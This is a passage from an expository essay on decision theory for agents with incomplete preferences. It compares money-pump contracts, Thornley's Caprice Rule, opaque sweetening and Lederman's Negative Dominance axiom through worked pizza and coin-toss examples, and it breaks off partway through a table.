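2. Set p and r to 1 and check whether B is now more or less frequent than it was without the contract.
3. If B is less frequent, keep p at 1 and lower r. At r = 0 the pair takes on B and never gives it up for A+, so B is more frequent than it was without the contract. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that passes from one side of a number to the other must equal it somewhere on the way, so some value of r leaves the frequency of B unchanged.
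4. If B is more frequent, keep r at 1 and lower p instead.

With the one-in-four coin, accepting both swaps makes B less frequent, so p stays at 1 and r falls to one third. The pair ends up with B three-quarters of the time, as it would have without a contract, and with A+ instead of A the rest of the time. This is worth (1.5, 2.75), a quarter of a point more on each function than refusing both swaps.

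### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers one outcome to another and has a gap between each of them and some third outcome. They argue that such preferences always allow a contract like the one above, so the agent has a reason to keep filling gaps until no three outcomes fit this pattern.

A utility function can represent the agent's remaining preferences. To construct it, we group outcomes so that the agent has no preference between members of the same group. Without strong incompleteness, if the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second. The groups therefore form a ranking, and each outcome's utility is its group's position in that ranking.

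This construction treats any remaining gap as a tie. In the one-in-four example, the random draw leaves the gap between B and A+ open two times in three, and the pair then counts as ranking B and A+ equally, both above A. But if the menu also included a slightly better anchovy pizza, the pair would prefer it to B and have a gap between A+ and each anchovy pizza, so there would be another contract to sign. The more finely graded the options are, the closer the argument pushes an agent towards having no gaps.

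The function ranks outcomes but does not specify how the agent ranks lotteries. A reader asked whether the result yields an agent that maximises expected utility, since that also requires the independence axiom. Wentworth replied that he had not looked much into violations of independence.

Another reader thought the contract would miss some of the gains it was meant to secure. In the example, from the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, offers of B for A arrive at random at an average rate of one, and offers of A+ for B at a rate of three. The reader understood the contract as always accepting B for A and accepting A+ for B one time in three. If one offer of each kind arrives, the agent gets from A to A+ only a third of the time, and the reader counted the other two thirds as missed gains. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell claimed only that some contract improves on refusing, not that they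 had found the best one. He could also have replied that in those two thirds of cases the agent ends up with B, and by its original preferences A+ is no improvement on B.

### What the contract depends on

The contract depends on several conditions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

John and David have to agree, at least roughly, about which offers are coming. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although bets or insurance might compensate for this. The coin example leaves a fair amount of room for disagreement. John loses one point when A becomes B and gains two when B becomes A+, while David gains two from the first trade and loses one from the second. Some contract will benefit them both as long as John's odds on heads are less than four times David's. If David thinks the coin is fair, such a contract exists unless John puts the chance of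 heads at 80 percent or more. A single agent has this problem only if it is undecided about the odds instead of having one probability function.

Both offers must also have some chance of arriving. Lorell notes in a comment that the contract cannot work as written if the pair assigns zero probability to an offer of B for A. Another commenter gave an example with irreversible outcomes. John and David each prefer to survive, and some of the contract's trades would require bringing one of them back to life. Wentworth agreed that the argument may fail when a trade has zero probability. A weaker version remains, in which the agent is indifferent between filling the gap and leaving it open.

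A topping may also be worth having for what it can be traded for later. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David have a reason to hold mushroom even though neither likes it much. Wentworth and Lorell think the argument mostly survives if each function measures what a pizza is worth at a given time, including its value in future trades. But these values change as time runs out or new information arrives, so John and David would have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

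The pair also ignores future trades whenever it trades, yet it signs a contract for the sake of future trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and suggest that it makes sense if something other than the agent does the planning, such as a designer who sets the agent's preferences beforehand, evolution, or the training process that shapes a neural network.

### The Caprice Rule

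In place of the short-sighted veto, Thornley proposes in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* what he calls the Caprice Rule, after a rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. It has two parts:

- Do not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that ranks at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one.
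- Choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the sequences that remain.

An agent following this rule will not settle for anything worse than an option it turned down earlier or one it will be able to get later. Petersen's DSM compares plans in much the same way.

With the fair coin, the Caprice Rule rules out refusing both swaps and permits the other three plans. Thornley concludes that the rule already shifts probability from A to A+, so a contract would add nothing. The agent's preferences also remain incomplete, since it may still choose either A or B when offered only those two.

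This works for the fair coin but not for every coin. When heads comes up one time in four, refusing both swaps is worth (1.25, 2.5), and none of the other three plans beats it. Accepting both swaps, or only A+ for B, is worse on the second function, and accepting only B for A is worse on the first. The Caprice Rule therefore permits the agent to refuse both, although the randomised contract would have given it (1.5, 2.75). The same is true whenever the chance of heads is below one third or above two thirds.

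Thornley can close this loophole by counting randomised plans, such as "accept A+ one time in three", among the available sequences. His rule allows this, and any agent that can toss a coin can follow such plans. But an agent that only compares definite sequences of trades could still gain from Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

### An offer that may never come

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades it will be able to make. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't yet know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth allowed that chance nodes might deal with this in principle, and Thornley used them to extend the rule.

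Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and an offer of A+ for B follows with probability q. If the agent always takes that offer, the first choice is between A and a lottery over A+ and B:

value of the swap = q × (3, 2) + (1 − q) × (1, 3) = (1 + 2q, 3 − q)

Keeping A is worth (2, 1). The swap is always worth more on the second function, and it is worth at least as much on the first when q is one half or more. In that case the agent prefers to swap, and the Caprice Rule forbids it to keep A. When q is below one half, the agent has a gap between the two options and may choose either.

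Thornley gives an everyday case to show why a small chance of an improvement should not eliminate a preferential gap. Someone who can't decide between careers in accounting and music need not choose music just because it has a slight chance of leading to the accounting career with an extra dollar of salary.

The threshold of one half assumes that the agent is sure to take A+. Thornley lets it take A+ only with some probability, since it has a gap between A+ and B, and this can lead it to pass up a plan it prefers. Suppose the offer of A+ follows the swap four times in five, and the agent expects to toss a fair coin when it comes. It then predicts a two-in-five chance that the swap ends in A+, which makes the swap worth (1.8, 2.6). It has a gap between this lottery and A, so it concludes that it may keep A. But it could also have planned to swap and always take A+, which is worth (2.6, 2.2),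 and it prefers that to keeping A. Thornley says that neither choice is dominated when the agent has no preference between A and the lottery it predicts. That is true only if the agent can't decide beforehand how it will respond to the second offer. If it can, and it compares whole plans, it will not keep A in this example.

### Whether small trees hide the problem

In all of Thornley's examples, the agent was indifferent between keeping its preferences and completing them. Wentworth attributed this to the small decision trees, which leave out most possible trades, since an agent gains nothing by filling a gap between two options if it will never trade one for the other.

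We can test this with a slightly larger tree. Suppose the agent is in one of four equally likely situations: it holds A and can swap for B, holds B and can swap for A, holds B and can swap for A+, or holds A+ and can swap for B. Every trade across a gap now has a positive probability of being offered. The agent has sixteen plans, since it can accept or refuse in each situation.

Any plan that sometimes ends with A instead of B, and sometimes with B instead of A+, can be improved. Reversing both choices raises the chance of A+ by as much as it lowers the chance of A. This rules out nine plans, including the one that refuses every trade, and leaves seven.

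| Choices between A and B | Choices between B and A+ | Value | Completion that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B both times | B both times | (1, 3) | B on top |
| B both times | One of each | (1.5, 2.75) | B level with A+ |
| B both times | A+ both times | (2, 2.5) | B between A+ and A |
| One of each | A+ both times | (2.25, 2) | B level with A |
| A both times | A+ both times | (2.5, 1.5) | B at the bottom |

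The agent can choose "one of each" in two ways, by refusing both swaps or accepting both, so five rows cover seven plans.

Wentworth was partly right. With every trade possible, each remaining plan fits one of the five completions, as long as a tie allows the agent to go either way. But the agent still doesn't prefer any completion to its plan, because there are gaps between all five values. Only an agent that refuses every trade, and so gets (1.75, 2.25), would gain by filling its gaps. The extra offers make the planner behave more like an agent with complete preferences, but they don't give it a reason to become one.

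### A far-sighted designer

Thornley also presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that missed gains will push an agent to complete its preferences. If the agent foresees a trade, it can plan for it and keep its preferences incomplete. If it doesn't foresee the trade, it won't know that it missed anything and so will have no reason to change. He compares such an agent to a person who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to them, would have won.

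This leaves the possibility that Wentworth and Lorell suggested, in which a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley argues that even here, avoiding dominated plans does not always require complete preferences. In his example, the agent will face one of two money pumps, each with probability one half. Both start with a choice between A and B. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, a slightly better version of B. The agent can't see past the first choice, and it takes A with probability p. It misses a sure gain if it takes A in the first pump or B in the second, and the probability of this is

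½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. The designer could complete the agent's preferences by making it always take A or always take B, but the agent would miss a gain just as often. If the pump with A+ has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, always taking B lowers the chance of a missed gain to 0.4 but no further. To do better, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule with its gaps intact.

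But the size of the missed gain also matters. Thornley notes that a designer should not always minimise the chance of a dominated plan. Suppose B+ is worth (1.5, 3.5), half a point more than B on both functions, and the agent takes the second offer whenever it comes. If it always starts with A, it ends up with A or B+ with equal chances, which gives expected utilities of (1.75, 2.25). If it always starts with B, it ends up with A+ or B with equal chances, which gives (2, 2.5). The second plan is better on both functions, so a designer who compares expected utilities on each would make the agent always start with B, even though it misses a gain half the time either way. So Thornley's example shows that the designer gains nothing by filling the gap when the two improvements are the same size, but it doesn't show this when one is larger.

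Even where the designer's version of the argument succeeds, it shows that a designer would close the agent's gaps. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that a capable agent will notice what it loses through its gaps and close them itself. As Thornley points out, human designers could choose to leave the gaps open for the sake of safety, though he accepts that training by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, might make this difficult. Another commenter thought that such selection pressure was the real reason to expect advanced agents to be coherent. If so, whether gaps survive depends largely on what the training process rewards.

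### Later objections in the thread

Gillen, another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?*, objected to the claim that the agent may keep A when an offer of A+ is unlikely. An agent that swaps A for B, then takes A+ if it is offered, ends up with either A+ or B. It prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A to B, so Gillen argued that swapping should count as the better plan however small the chance of A+.

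Thornley replied that the principle behind this objection leads to cyclic preferences. The principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives a better outcome in some state of the world and, in every other state, gives an outcome that is either at least as good as the second's or has a gap with it. Thornley's counterexample uses two fixed outcomes and two tickets whose outcomes depend on the same coin flip. As before, a plus or minus sign marks a slightly better or worse version of an outcome, and this version still has a gap with the other kind of outcome.

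| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First ticket | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second ticket | A− | B+ |

In each row, one entry is better than the entry below it, and there is a gap between the other entry and the one below it. The second ticket compares with B in the same way, because B+ is better than B and there is a gap between A− and B. Under the principle, the agent would therefore prefer B to the first ticket, the first ticket to A, A to the second ticket, and the second ticket to B. The table shows that Thornley did not need to switch the states between comparisons, which Gillen suspected he had done. The counterexample succeeds, and the agent may keep its gap when A+ is unlikely.

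Gillen also tried to build a new money pump, in which the agent could pay a small fee before its first choice to have its preferences completed. If the agent would otherwise sometimes end up with A, it could replace that chance of A with a chance of A+ without changing the chance of B. Gillen withdrew the idea after realising that an agent following the Caprice Rule never ends up with A in the single-sweetening tree, where the offer of A+ is certain.

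But Gillen's pump can work when the offer is uncertain. Suppose A+ follows the swap two times in five. The Caprice Rule permits both keeping A, worth (2, 1), and swapping and staying with B, worth (1, 3). Tossing a fair coin to choose between these plans is worth (1.5, 2), while swapping and taking A+ whenever possible is worth (1.8, 2.6), so the agent would pay a small fee to be bound to that last plan. The two-branch tree with the fair coin has the same problem. An agent that picks at random between accepting only B for A and accepting only A+ for B can expect (1.75, 2.25), while accepting both is worth (2, 2.5).

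The loss comes from the random choice, since either plan is acceptable if the agent follows it. An agent can avoid the loss by treating its coin toss as part of a plan and comparing that plan with the others. Choosing at random does no harm when A+ and B are the only options. But Thornley treats choosing at random between two options as the behavioural sign of a gap, so a designer who trains an agent to choose this way needs to check whether some third plan is better than the random choice.

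Even an agent that avoids every such loss may have no reason to protect its gaps. One commenter argued that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences one decision at a time. Thornley replied that the agent would first have to choose from a wide enough array of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. But he accepted that the agent would be indifferent to having its gaps filled. An agent with a gap between X and Y loses nothing, by its current standards, if it comes to choose X every time, whereas an agent that prefers X to Y will resist a change that makes it choose Y.

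Thornley suggested two possible remedies. The first is Tim L. Williamson's argument that agents will often prefer to keep the gaps in their preferences, because filling them would lead the agents to choose among other options in ways that look bad from their present point of view. Thornley had read only a short version of the argument and was not convinced by it. The second is to train the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, which he said he would not want to rely on.

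## Gambles that are better overall but not outcome by outcome

When a fair coin decides which swap John and David can make, refusing both swaps is worth half a point less on each function than accepting both. But however the coin lands, an agent that refused doesn't prefer what it would have got by accepting to what it has. Philosophers were arguing about choices like this long before Wentworth and Lorell described their contract, and much of that debate goes back to a puzzle in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010).

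### Two boxes and a dollar

Caspar Hare imagines that he has a preferential gap between two items, A and B, and that adding a dollar to either one would not make him prefer it to the other. A coin toss decides which item goes in which of two opaque boxes, and a second toss decides which box also gets a dollar. Hare sees the dollar go into the right-hand box, but he doesn't know which item is in which box. He may take one box. In the table, a plus sign marks an item that comes with the dollar.

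| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B+ | A+ |

He may take the right box, but two plausible principles imply different answers about whether he must. This kind of case is called opaque sweetening.

Stochastic dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson define it, requires an agent to prefer gamble G to gamble H if two conditions hold:

- for every outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as H to yield something the agent likes at least as much as X;
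- for some outcome, G is more likely than H to do so.

They illustrate this with two gambles on a coin toss. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who likes money should choose the first, because it gives an even chance of $4 or $2 rather than $3 or $1. In Hare's case, each box gives an even chance of something at least as good as A and an even chance of something at least as good as B. Only the right box gives any chance of something as good as A+ or B+, so the agent must prefer it.

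Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer G to H if, in every state, it does not prefer G's outcome to H's. The right box yields B+ on heads and A+ on tails, while the left box yields A on heads and B on tails. In both states the agent has a preference gap between the two boxes' outcomes, so it may take the left box and forgo the extra dollar in the right one.

The right box is better under the set-of-utilities model, as it is under stochastic dominance. Every function in the set assigns A+ a higher utility than A and B+ a higher utility than B, so the right box has the higher average utility on every function. Hare leaned towards a similar theory, called prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. The left box doesn't have the highest expected utility on any completion, so prospectism doesn't permit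 it. An agent that wants to use the permission in Statewise Maximality therefore has to value lotteries in some other way.

### The case for leaving the dollar

Hare gave arguments on both sides. One is that if the agent could look inside the boxes, he would have no preference between their contents. He already knows this, so it seems permissible for him to have no preference now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent should not always defer to its better-informed self. Suppose one ticket yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields the reverse. The agent knows that it will not be indifferent between the tickets once the coin has landed, but it should be indifferent between them now. Anyone who defends the left box in this way has to explain why the agent should adopt its future lack of preference now, but not its future lack of indifference.

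Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, imagines a donor who must deliver cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, where neither outcome would be better than the other or exactly as good. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would appreciate a lift. The set-of-utilities model requires the donor to drive east. Schoenfield thinks that either direction is permissible, because the donor knows that neither will lead to a better outcome than the other. She argues that we care about expected value only because we care about value and often don't know which option will produce more of it. She says that a theory that still requires the donor to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

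Francis and Gustafsson agree that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Someone with a gap between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet usually has reasons on both sides, since law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Suppose these careers are the items in Hare's boxes. The right box gives more fulfilment on heads and less on tails, and these differences cancel out. It gives less pay on heads and more on tails, but it comes out ahead on pay overall because it has the extra dollar either way. The right box is therefore better once both pay and fulfilment are counted. On their view, the agent with the fetish is the one that cares about the overall ranking of outcomes and ignores the reasons behind it.

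This reply works well when the reasons add up, as they do in the pizza example, but less well when they interact. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield use such a case against another of Hare's arguments, that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and there is no reason to take the left. In their counterexample, a charity puts vouchers for a suit shop and a casual clothes shop in two boxes and adds a dollar to the right one. If the coin landed heads, it also adds a suit to each box. The recipient would much rather have the suit with the casual voucher than any outcome with the suit-shop voucher. Only the left box can provide that combination, so it is clearly the one to take. Yet each box offers an even chance of either voucher and an even chance of a suit, so if the reasons are listed separately, the dollar is the only difference.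 Bales and colleagues conclude that agents should compare whole outcomes. The counterexample defeats Hare's argument from reasons but doesn't count against stochastic dominance, which also compares whole outcomes and doesn't favour the right box here.

Their positive argument is an analogy. Ordinary dominance reasoning permits an option that is at least as good as every alternative in every state. They propose that an option should also be permissible if it is no worse than any alternative in any state. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody argues that the analogy fails. If two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, the agent is indifferent between them in every state, and they don't differ in any way that matters to it. But if each is merely no worse than the other, the agent may have a gap in every state instead of being indifferent.

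But Doody thinks prospectism has a more serious problem. It sometimes forbids an option that is never worse than the alternative and is better in some states. Three gambles from Francis and Gustafsson's paper help show how this can happen. Each state has a probability of one third.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

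G1 is better than G2 in state 1, with a gap between them in the other two states. G2 compares with G3 in the same way, and so does G3 with G1. Like Thornley with his four gambles, Francis and Gustafsson use this cycle to argue against the principle that an agent must prefer a gamble that is better in some states and worse in none.

All three original gambles offer the same three prizes with the same chances, so if every prize in G1 becomes very slightly worse, stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer G2. Yet G1 is still better than G2 in state 1 and no worse in the other states. Doody finds this kind of verdict implausible, and the example shows what is odd about it, though the circle suggests that G1's advantage in state 1 was worth little to begin with.

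### The case for taking it

Hare's simplest argument for the right box relies on a second gamble with the same two prizes, but with the sides of the coin swapped. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, calls this gamble the right box's twin. The twin yields A+ on heads and B+ on tails, so it is better than the left box however the coin lands. If the agent is indifferent between the right box and its twin, it should prefer the right box to the left box too.

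Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), argues that stochastic dominance is the right way to compare lotteries even when some outcomes are not comparable. Comparing options state by state is not always legitimate. Bales and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores an air-raid siren because they will either die or survive, and in either case would rather not spend the time in a shelter. This reasoning fails because sheltering changes the chance of dying. Bader thinks that when state-by-state comparison does work, it works because the outcomes compared are equally probable, not because they belong to the same state. If that is right, the agent may compare the A in the left box with the A+ in the right box, although one comes up on heads and the other on tails.

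Someone who favours the left box can deny this. Francis and Gustafsson therefore try to derive the agent's indifference between twins from weaker assumptions. These include transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore any states in which they yield the same outcome. They call an agent "coin-flip indifferent" between X and Y if it does not mind which of them comes with heads and which with tails. The argument has two stages.

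The first stage shows that coin-flip indifference is transitive. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X | Z | Y |
| G2 | Y | Z | X |
| G3 | Z | Y | X |
| G4 | Z | X | Y |

1. G1 and G2 both yield Z in state 2. In the other states they swap X and Y, so the agent is indifferent between them.
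2. G2 and G3 both yield X in state 3. In the other states they swap Y and Z, so the agent is indifferent again.
3. G3 and G4 both yield Z in state 1 and swap X and Y elsewhere, which gives a third indifference.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G1 and G4.
5. G1 and G4 both yield Y in state 3. Ignoring that state leaves a swap of X and Z, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

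The second stage adds an outcome C that is worse than both A and B in every way the agent cares about. In the pizza example, C could be an empty box.

1. A is better than C in every respect, so no incomparability is involved and the agent should not mind which side of the coin brings which. It is therefore coin-flip indifferent between A and C.
2. For the same reason, it is coin-flip indifferent between C and B.
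3. By the first stage, it is coin-flip indifferent between A and B. The left box is therefore as good as a box that yields B on heads and A on tails.
4. The right box yields B+ on heads and A+ on tails, which is better than that box in both states.
5. By transitivity, the agent prefers the right box to the left.

One objection is that the opening step of the second stage looks like a restatement of stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the challenge to stochastic dominance concerned only incomparable outcomes, whereas this step involves comparable ones. A critic who rejects the step gives up almost all reasoning from probabilities. Francis and Gustafsson also deny that the argument makes A and B comparable. Apples and oranges may each be better than poison even if no common scale shows which is better by more.

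The Sure-Thing Principle is more controversial. The economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem reasonable but violate it, although Francis and Gustafsson think there are independent grounds for calling those choices irrational. Lederman gives an argument that doesn't depend on the principle. In it, a collector called Mira values marbles and matchsticks in proportion to their number, doesn't care about risk, and has many gaps between losing some of one and gaining some of the other. She can play one of two games.

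| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick game | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| Marble game | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

Each game involves only one good, so it seems fine to value each game at its average. The matchstick game averages out to nothing and the marble game to one marble, so Mira should prefer the marble game. But whichever way the coin lands, she has a gap between the two results, so Statewise Maximality permits her not to prefer the marble game. Lederman regards this as strong evidence against the principle.

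Defenders of the left box also lack a good general theory. Hare developed one, deferentialism, but then rejected it. Schoenfield thinks it is probably a good place to start, but Lederman shows that it would permit Mira to turn down a coin flip that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails. Doody argues in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that every decision theory for such agents must violate some constraint that looks plausible. Even so, rejecting stochastic dominance seems worse, since it disrupts choices that don't involve incomparable outcomes.

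### The same pattern in the two-branch tree

Francis and Gustafsson don't discuss Wentworth and Lorell's contract, so the match between the two cases is derived here from their definitions. With a fair coin, refusing both swaps yields A on heads and B on tails, while accepting both yields B on heads and A+ on tails. This is Hare's case with the bonus attached to only one of the two prizes. Both plans give an even chance of B, but the other possible prize is A if the agent refuses and A+ if it accepts, so accepting both stochastically dominates refusing both. But the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, the two outcomes on heads, and between B and A+, the two outcomes on tails. Statewise Maximality therefore permits it not to prefer accepting.

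Francis and Gustafsson's argument works here as well. By coin-flip indifference, the refusing plan is as good as a gamble that yields B on heads and A on tails. Accepting both matches that gamble on heads and beats it on tails. (The tree doesn't offer the intermediate gamble, but the agent only needs preferences about it.)

The two plans match only when the odds are even. If heads comes up one time in four, refusing gives a three in four chance of B and accepting gives a one in four chance, so neither plan stochastically dominates the other. Bales and colleagues found that Hare's case also depends on even odds. If a die roll determines where the items go, and the right box holds B five times in six, prospectism permits taking either box. They count this against the theory, because the dollar seems no less attractive than it does at even odds.

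The randomised contract in *Why Not Subagents?* overcomes this problem. It leaves the chance of B unchanged and turns some or all of the chance of A into a chance of A+. When heads is more likely than tails, some chance of A remains, because the agent can get A+ only on tails. Signing therefore stochastically dominates refusing at any odds, provided that both offers are possible, and showing this requires no utilities. Yet each swap made under the contract crosses a gap in the agent's preferences. As long as the agent receives only one offer, signing never leaves it with an outcome it prefers to the one it would have had by refusing. So whether uncertainty about offers gives the agent a reason to cross its gaps depends on which principle is right.

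If the agent can receive both offers, one after the other, the principles no longer conflict in this way. The agent can go from A to B and then to A+, which it prefers to A, so Statewise Maximality no longer implies that the agent may refuse.

The tree also differs from Hare's boxes in timing. Hare chooses without knowing where the items are, but the agent in the tree sees how the coin landed before it responds to an offer. By then it faces an ordinary choice between A and B, or between B and A+, and stochastic dominance doesn't favour either option. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that compares plans before the toss and sticks to the one it chose.

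### Losses and gaps under each principle

If rationality requires respecting stochastic dominance, an agent that refuses both swaps follows a dominated plan and is exploited in the tree. Statewise Maximality allows, but does not require, the agent to lack the preference that would make refusing dominated. An agent without that preference can refuse both swaps without doing worse by its own standards. Petersen's agents do have the preference, because they average over outcomes on every function and so prefer to accept.

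The permission also doesn't extend to losses that are certain. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden in which the agent knows that one box holds a safari holiday and the other a scuba holiday. On Monday the agent puts $50 in a box of its choice, and on Tuesday it takes a box. If it puts the money with the safari and then takes the scuba holiday, it loses $50 for certain, because it could have put the money with the scuba holiday. No coin is involved, so both principles count against that plan.

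Repetition makes refusal harder to defend, even when each round is uncertain. Suppose the agent goes through the fair-coin tree three times and cares about its total score on each function. If the coin lands heads once and tails twice, refusing every swap gives (4, 7) and accepting every swap gives (7, 7). If it lands heads twice and tails once, refusing gives (5, 5) and accepting gives (5, 8). Accepting comes out ahead unless all three tosses land the same way, so the chance is 75 percent. Over thirty rounds, the chance rises to about 96 percent, and accepting never comes out behind. Statewise Maximality supports refusing in a single round, but it does not support a policy of refusing once the agent evaluates two or more rounds together. It therefore gives an agent that meets many such offers little support for refusing, unless the agent treats each offer as though it were the only one.

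Stochastic dominance rules out planning to keep A when offered B and also to keep B when offered A+, but it does much less to close the gaps in the agent's preferences. Like the Caprice Rule, it leaves the other three plans open. The agent has to trade across at least one gap, but it can choose which, and it may choose differently next time. None of the five completions of its preferences fits the forbidden plan, while each of the other plans fits at least one. Stochastic dominance therefore makes the agent's choices in different branches consistent with complete preferences, but it doesn't determine where B belongs in the ranking.

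## How averaging creates preferences where outcomes have none

When stochastic dominance favours one gamble over another, the agent always prefers some prize of the better gamble to some prize of the worse one. In Hare's case, the right box might yield A+ and the left box might yield A. But an agent that follows the set-of-utilities model can prefer a gamble to what it already has, even though it doesn't prefer any of the gamble's prizes to what it has.

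### Ranking lotteries with a set of functions

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness, ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a parallel theory for agents with incomplete preferences. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought real people violate all of them, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

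In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a theorem that supports the set-of-utilities model. They assume that preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, and that the set of prizes is compact, as every finite set is. Then there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as preferred as another if and only if it has at least as much expected utility on every function in the set.

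*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes this as unanimity among complete rankings. Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Adding an average of John's and David's functions to the set changes nothing, because the average ranks one lottery above another whenever both of their functions do. Apart from changes like this, the set is unique.

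Dubra and colleagues keep Independence as an axiom. Under Independence, for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, L is at least as preferred as M if and only if a p chance of L and otherwise N is at least as preferred as a p chance of M and otherwise N. An agent that follows the set-of-utilities model always satisfies this, because N adds the same amount to the expected utility of both mixed lotteries under every utility function in the set.

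### Two trades and a coin

If we measure each score from what the agent already has, the status quo is (0, 0). One trade is worth (3, −1), which means it gains three points on the first function and loses one on the second. Another trade is worth (−1, 3). The agent has a gap between each trade and the status quo.

Suppose a fair coin decides which trade the agent gets. The expected utilities are

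½ × (3, −1) + ½ × (−1, 3) = (1, 1)

so the agent strictly prefers the coin toss to the status quo. It doesn't have to be a fair coin. If the chance of (3, −1) is p, the lottery is worth (4p − 1, 3 − 4p), and the agent prefers it to the status quo whenever p is between one quarter and three quarters.

The completions of the agent's preferences explain why it prefers the coin toss. With weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, the trades are worth 4w − 1 and 3 − 4w. These values always add up to 2, so at least one trade is better than the status quo under every weighting, but which one depends on w. Neither trade is better under every weighting, so the agent doesn't prefer either one to the status quo. It does prefer the fair coin toss, because the toss is worth exactly 1 whatever the weighting.

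### The Negative Dominance axiom

Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that rules out this preference. Under Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers lottery f to lottery g must also prefer some outcome with a positive chance under f to some outcome with a positive chance under g.

Negative Dominance is hard to dispute for an agent with complete preferences. For such an agent, it means only that if every possible outcome of g is at least as preferred as every possible outcome of f, then g is at least as preferred as f. It is also weaker than Statewise Maximality, because it compares every prize of one gamble with every prize of the other, regardless of which side of the coin yields each prize. It therefore allows a preference for Hare's right box. It also allows John and David to prefer signing their contract, since signing might yield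 A+ and refusing might yield A.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman applies the axiom to Mira, the collector. The "Hard Game" gives her four matchsticks for two marbles if a coin lands heads, and four marbles for two matchsticks if it lands tails. She has a gap between each trade and what she has now. On average, the game gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would happily accept as a gift. But she doesn't care about coin tosses in themselves, and she will end up with one of the trades, not the average. Lederman asks what could explain a preference for the game if she prefers neither trade to what she has now.

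To make the preference look stranger, he first offers Mira a choice among the two trades and the status quo. She has no preference among the three. Then he withdraws the offer and lets her choose only between the status quo and a coin toss that picks one of the trades. Under the set-of-utilities model, she must now choose the toss.

A defender of the model can reply that Mira could have tossed her own coin when all three options were available. If she compares whole plans, including randomised ones, tossing a coin between the trades beats the status quo, so she already had a reason not to keep what she had. A rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi also excludes the status quo, without using a coin. It permits only options that are best on at least one way of weighing the agent's values, and when both trades are available, the status quo isn't best on any. Lederman finds this implausible, since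 the rule lets Mira keep what she has when she is offered either trade alone. The reply about the coin shows that the model is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that Mira should value a toss at the average value of its outcomes.

Repetition weakens the case for refusing here, as it did under Statewise Maximality. Over two rounds of the version with (3, −1) and (−1, 3), there is an even chance that the outcomes add up to (2, 2), which the agent prefers to the status quo. Negative Dominance therefore no longer rules out a preference for playing both rounds.

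### How Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence

Lederman doesn't think the Hard Game alone is much of a puzzle, because the obvious response is to stop averaging both goods at once. The average leaves out how the goods are distributed across the prizes. An even chance of (3, 3) and (−1, −1) also averages (1, 1), but an agent could reasonably want that gamble and not the one between the two trades.

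The puzzle arises because weaker assumptions lead to the same preference. One is that the agent prefers any outcome that is better on one score and no worse on the other. Another, which Lederman calls Unidimensional Expectations, is that the agent is indifferent between a lottery and its average when the lottery's prizes differ on only one score. This roughly amounts to valuing each good in proportion to its amount and being neutral about risk. It does not cover gambles that trade one good against the other. Lederman proves that these assumptions conflict with Negative Dominance if the agent also satisfies Independence.

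Here is his proof with the numbers changed to fit the two trades above. It uses a fair four-sided die, first with one set of prizes and then with a better set.

| Side | Original prize | Improved prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
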